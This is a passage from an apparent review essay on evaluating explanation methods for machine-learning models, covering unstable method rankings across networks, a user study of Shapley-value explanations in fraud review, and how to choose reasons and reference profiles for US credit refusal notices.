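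The same study tested whether a ranking of methods on one network holds on another. It used the pointing game, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box drawn around the object. The average correlation between the rankings for two networks was 0.35, and it was 0.17 between a standard convolutional network and one of the newest transformers. Grad-CAM's score fell from 0.98 on the convolutional network to 0.55 on that transformer, below the 0.61 that random points get.

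Klein and colleagues were more optimistic. In LATEC, rankings mostly carried over between datasets and networks for the same type of data, but not from images to 3D scans or point clouds. The two studies conflict less than the summaries suggest. The main exceptions to LATEC's stable rankings were LRP and the Grad-CAM family, and Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ also had the largest drops in the newer study. LATEC also averaged over many metrics, while the correlation of 0.35 comes from one metric on which many scores were nearly tied. On one of the eight networks, nine of the 11 methods scored between 0.88 and 0.92, so their order may be close to arbitrary, and that lowers the correlation.

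The pointing game is also easy to score well on. When Nishankar and colleagues measured how much of the credit fell inside the object's exact outline, the perfect scores dropped to between 0.50 and 0.60, and VarGrad matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. A published ranking can therefore change with the network, the metric or a setting within the metric. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. Elangovan and Ting cite a 2024 study by Duan and colleagues in which the order of eight methods varied markedly with the architecture, the dataset and the evaluation settings.

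The eight networks ranged from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so the study can't separate the effect of a network's design from the effect of its size. This matters less to someone choosing a method than to researchers. Tomsett and colleagues advised users to run reliability checks on their own model and data. The newer results make that advice more important, since a ranking from a standard convolutional network may not hold for the one they have deployed.

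## Fraud reviews and credit refusals: choosing a test by its use

Tomsett and colleagues advise checking a metric's reliability on one's own model, but that still leaves open which metric to use. One way to choose is to ask what the explanation is for. A fraud analyst uses it to decide whether a payment is risky, and a refused loan applicant uses it to find out what went wrong. In 2026 researchers studied fraud review with an experiment and credit refusals with a legal and mathematical argument.

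### One estimator for eight Shapley values

Inês Oliveira e Silva and six co-authors from the fraud-detection company Feedzai and the University of Porto report the experiment in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*. They compared eight value functions:

- Two replace the unknown features with a fixed baseline, either zero or the mean.
- One draws them evenly from a range, whatever the data look like.
- Three are the marginal, joint-marginal and conditional versions.
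- "Search counterfactual" takes them from altered copies of the case for which the model gives a chosen output.
- "Filtered conditional" takes them from real cases whose score falls within a chosen range.

The team trained neural networks to output Shapley values directly, using the same procedure for all eight versions so that only the value function differed. Comparing existing packages wouldn't isolate the value function, because they also use different shortcuts and have different amounts of sampling noise. For each training case, the procedure draws four random sets of features, computes the value function for each set, and adjusts the network so that the attributions of the features in each set add up to its value as closely as possible.

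The team checked the networks against KernelSHAP runs with many samples and concluded that the networks were accurate enough to attribute any remaining differences to the value functions. That is fair for six of the value functions, for which the network and KernelSHAP agreed on the most important feature 80% to 90% of the time. But they agreed only 63% of the time for conditional values and 53% for search counterfactual values.

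### What 37 reviewers did with the explanations

The 37 participants made 3,735 case reviews, about 100 each, on five datasets covering maternal health, credit, home-equity loans, income and card fraud. Only five participants were professional fraud analysts. For each case they saw the model's risk score, the case's data and a bar chart of the four largest attributions, with short automatically generated sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". In the control condition they saw no explanation. They then chose "risk" or "no risk" and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. Each participant worked with several versions in random order, without knowing which was which.

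The table shows the main results. The last three columns are odds ratios from a regression that allows for differences between reviewers, datasets and cases. An odds ratio of 1 means the same as with no explanation for accuracy and confidence, and the average across the explanations for clarity.

| Value function | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
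|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 0.11 | 0.88 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Mean baseline | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Marginal | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Joint-marginal | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Search counterfactual | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Filtered conditional | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

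No version led on every metric. Filtered conditional values had the best insertion score and the most concentrated credit, but they changed the most when the input changed slightly. Uniform values were the most stable but among the worst on insertion. Reviewers were most confused by the two versions with the best insertion scores, filtered conditional and the zero baseline.

The team then tested whether an explanation's metric scores predicted how the reviewer rated that case. None of the metrics had a positive association with clarity or confidence, and reviewers were less confident when the credit was concentrated on a few features. This may be partly because sparsity depends on all 54 features in the fraud data, but reviewers saw only four bars on the screen. They couldn't tell whether the other 50 features shared a lot of credit or none.

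A faithfulness metric that fails to predict clarity may still measure faithfulness well, since a faithful account of an odd model may be confusing. But the result is a problem for anyone who uses such metrics to choose explanations for people. The team advises people to keep the metrics for debugging and to test usefulness with users.

None of the explanations reliably improved accuracy or made typical reviews faster, and the zero baseline made the median review about 16% slower. But the accuracy estimates are imprecise. For joint-marginal values, the 95% interval for the odds ratio of a correct decision runs from about 0.8 to 1.7. If reviewers were right 70% of the time without an explanation, that interval corresponds to 65% to 80% with one. For marginal values, which most SHAP users get, the interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.1, so any gain is probably small.

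Confidence rose, most clearly for conditional, search counterfactual and mean-baseline values. An odds ratio of 1.58 would raise the share of "strong" ratings from 40% to 51%. The abstract's claim that explanations consistently increased confidence is too strong, because the increases for marginal, joint-marginal, uniform and zero-baseline values were small enough to be due to chance. The two versions with the largest increases were also the ones the networks estimated worst, so reviewers may have been responding partly to estimation errors.

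The team sees a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Higher confidence without better decisions is a reason to worry about this, but it isn't direct evidence. A more direct test would check whether reviewers followed a wrong score more often when it came with an explanation.

Five of the seven authors list Feedzai as an affiliation. Commercial bias is unlikely to explain why the study found no accuracy gain, since the findings don't help sell explanations. Feedzai's needs did affect the scope, because the team left out causal Shapley values as too slow for live transactions. The fraud data are proprietary, but the team released the review records and the rest of the code. The study covers only tabular data, and its controlled sessions can't show how analysts adapt over months.

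### Two faithful explanations in opposite order

Shanklin and colleagues ask why faithfulness metrics disagree. Two of their examples, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, come from research on text. Both apply to explanations that consist of a set of important features. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's score when we keep only those features, so a small drop is good. Comprehensiveness is the drop when we remove them, so a large drop is good.

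In their example, a model has four yes/no features and gives a score of 20 when all four are 1. One explanation lists features 2 and 3, and another lists features 3 and 4.

| Named features | Score with only these | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without these | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 7 | 13 | 5 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 14 | 1 | 19 |

The first explanation is better on sufficiency and the second on comprehensiveness. A third explanation, which ranks features 1 and 2 highest, has a perfect score on infidelity but is worse than the other two on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The example contains no sampling noise or mistakes.

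Shanklin and colleagues describe each metric by three choices: which inputs it compares with the original, how it evaluates the model's response to each, and how it combines the results. They rewrote eight metrics in this form, and each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. Four of the rewritten metrics are below.

| Metric | Comparisons | What counts in the explanation's favour | How the results are combined |
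|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The input with only the named features | The score stays high | One comparison |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the named features | The score falls | One comparison |
| PGI | Copies with noise on the top-ranked features | The score moves in either direction | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Copies with random sets of features replaced | Bigger drops for sets with more total credit | Correlation |

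They conclude that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement. An explanation should describe the model's behaviour accurately, but we can only check accuracy against a definite claim, and a list of features doesn't contain one. The list could mean that the prediction depends on these features, which is what comprehensiveness measures, or that these features are enough to produce the prediction, which is what sufficiency measures. On this view, we can settle a disagreement between metrics by working out what the explanation means in the setting where people use it.

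They also consider two other sources of disagreement. One is that the metrics might be noisy measures of the same quantity, but noise can't explain the example above, where every score is exact. The other is that researchers might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is. Shanklin and colleagues think this fits their eight metrics less well, because all eight judge an explanation by the model's scores on chosen inputs. That is partly because their rules admit only metrics of this kind. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the network's internal computation would disagree about the concept itself, and no choice of comparison inputs would satisfy them.

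### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues test their approach on US credit refusals. A lender that turns down a consumer must give the "principal reasons" or tell the applicant how to get them. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, lets lenders follow the same notice rules for business credit. Under the CFPB's official interpretation, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Lenders can't leave out a principal reason, but they don't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. In 2025 the CFPB withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms, and a 2026 rule changed other parts of the regulation, but the notice requirement is still in force.

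These rules settle part of the Shapley dispute. Conditional Shapley values can assign a nonzero value to a feature that the model ignores, so a lender that used them could send a notice citing a factor the model never scored. An auditor can reject that notice without deciding which value function is right in general.

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons. They worked at Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for it. The procedure has four steps:

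1. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
2. Group closely related features, such as several measures of late payments.
3. Divide the difference in log odds between the applicant and the reference among the groups, using Shapley values with the reference as the baseline.
4. Give the groups with the largest contributions as the reasons.

In their illustration, on simulated data, the model refuses anyone with a default risk above 25%. One refused applicant has a risk of 29.4%. The reference profile takes the 75th percentile of each feature, with the length of credit history reversed so that higher values mean more risk. Its risk is 1.6%. The applicant's short credit history accounts for 59% of the gap between the applicant and this profile, and recent credit inquiries account for 36%.

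Shanklin and colleagues think the setting justifies a reference much closer to the cut-off. The notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and one of the regulator's examples compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Notices are also supposed to help applicants see where they fell short. Nair and colleagues discuss using the nearest point on the decision boundary, so their procedure allows such a reference, but their illustration doesn't use one. The choice of reference could change the reasons given. Someone who barely qualifies may have much the same credit history as the refused applicant, in which case recent inquiries might be the first reason listed.

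Knowing that an explanation is for a credit refusal doesn't determine how to treat features that act together. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 to the log odds, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, independently. The Shapley values are 2 each for credit history and credit use, 3 for late payments and 2.5 for inquiries, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use alone would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the figure for credit use was a reporting error, the notice wouldn't prompt the applicant to check it.

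Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone doesn't always work either. If the model adds a penalty when at least one of two factors is bad, and both are, then correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking gives neither factor any weight. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to rank the factors, and they don't examine how the procedure's comparisons are judged and combined. So even in a setting with written rules and a stated purpose, their analysis justifies only one of several choices.

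### Two groups of borderline applicants

The choice of reference is also unsettled. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, tried two versions of a reference close to the cut-off. Sudjianto also co-wrote the Wells Fargo paper. They simulated credit records, trained a boosted-tree model to refuse the riskiest 20% of applicants, and compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had only just passed. They picked the 50 either at random from this group or by similarity to the applicant, judged by how often the model's trees sorted them into the same branches as the applicant.

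Switching between two groups of borderline applicants changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the simulation's true risk formula changed it for only about 7%, so the choice of group mattered much more than the model's errors.

One refused applicant has a seriously overdue account and uses 53% of their available credit. Positive numbers count against the applicant.

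| | Random references | Similar references |
|---|---|---|
| References with a late payment | 54% | 100% |
| References' average credit use | 53% | 27% |
| Contribution of late payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Contribution of credit use, balance and limit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Contribution of length of credit history | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total gap in log odds | 1.76 | 1.75 |

When the applicant is compared with the random group, the main reason for refusal is late payments, followed by the length of the credit history. The second reason would baffle the applicant, whose oldest account is more than 24 years old, compared with an average of under seven years in the reference group. But it describes the model correctly, because the researchers built the simulation so that a short history lowers the risk of people who use a lot of their credit, and the model learned this. When the applicant is compared with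 the similar group, the main reason is credit use, followed by late payments. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this applicant because the change was unusually large, but the 32% covers all the refused applicants they examined.

Both groups consist of people who barely passed, so both fit the purpose of the notice. The regulator's example uses the average among such applicants, which is closer to the random group, but the regulator gives it only as an example and doesn't require any particular method. There is also a good argument for the similar group, because it shows how this applicant differs from similar people whom the model approved. Sudjianto and Burakov call the choice a policy decision that attribution can't settle.

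They also tried to avoid reference applicants by measuring how much each part of the record changes the odds of default once the rest is known. If the risk is 10% without the information on credit use and 20% with it, the odds rise by a factor of 2.25, or 0.81 on the log scale. By this measure, both late payments (2.01) and credit use (1.05) count against the applicant in the table. But the measure describes how the record relates to default, and the law concerns the model's decision, so Sudjianto and Burakov don't offer it as a source of reasons.

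### Defining a correct explanation first

Haufe and colleagues argue that evaluation should start from a formal definition of a correct explanation. They say most researchers invent an algorithm first and then look for uses, so they end up defining the problem to fit the method. They propose that researchers instead find out what users need to know, turn it into a formal problem, design a method for that problem, analyse the method mathematically, and test it on data with known answers. Only then should researchers improve secondary qualities such as robustness.

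They don't accept user studies as a substitute for this. An expert may reject a correct explanation because the model found a pattern nobody knew about, or accept a wrong one because it looks familiar. The fraud experiment gives them some support, since a benchmark that ranked explanations by reviewers' confidence would have favored conditional and search counterfactual values, although neither improved decisions. But when an explanation is meant to help someone decide, the same experiment is a good argument for measuring people's decisions, which no formal definition of correctness can replace.

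Haufe and colleagues call for formal definitions, but like Shanklin and colleagues, they expect several notions of correctness, depending on who needs the explanation and why. They also concede that nobody can formally prove that a definition captures what users need, so people from several disciplines have to agree on it.

For the purposes they discuss, Haufe and colleagues require that a feature at least have a statistical association with the outcome before an explanation assigns it importance, which rules out suppressor variables. This requirement does not suit credit notices. If a lender's model scores a suppressor and it contributes heavily to a refusal, the rules require the lender to disclose it, whether or not it is associated with default on its own. An applicant who wants to become less likely to default needs the information that Haufe and colleagues ask for, but a notice that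 gave only that information would break the rules.

Formal definitions are most useful here for separating questions that the notice combines. Shanklin and colleagues list three purposes for notices: discouraging discrimination, helping applicants correct errors, and showing them how to improve. To discourage discrimination, an auditor needs to know which factors the model scored and how much they mattered. To correct errors, an applicant needs to know which entries in the record would change the decision if they were wrong. To improve, the applicant needs to know what would happen after a real change in their circumstances. No ranking of two or four reasons can answer all three questions. Haufe and colleagues cite work that formalised the third question and found that answering it generally requires complete knowledge of the causal relations between the features, which lenders rarely have.

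Choosing a test by how an explanation will be used therefore gives a clear answer when the explanation has a single, measurable use. Explanations in fraud review are meant to improve decisions, so the right test is whether reviewers decide better with them, especially when the model is wrong. None of the eight versions in the Feedzai study passed this test. For credit notices, the use rules out some procedures, such as citing factors the model ignores or comparing applicants only with people far from the cut-off, but it allows several others.

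That is a problem for an auditor, because a lender that can choose among acceptable procedures after seeing the results can pick the most convenient reason. The auditor can prevent this without knowing which procedure is best. The lender can be required to choose the reference group, the grouping of features and the rule for joint effects in advance, and the auditor can then recompute the reasons for the refusals with another acceptable reference group. If the leading reason changes, the lender can state both reasons. The applicant with the overdue account would then learn that both the late payments and the heavy use of credit counted against them.
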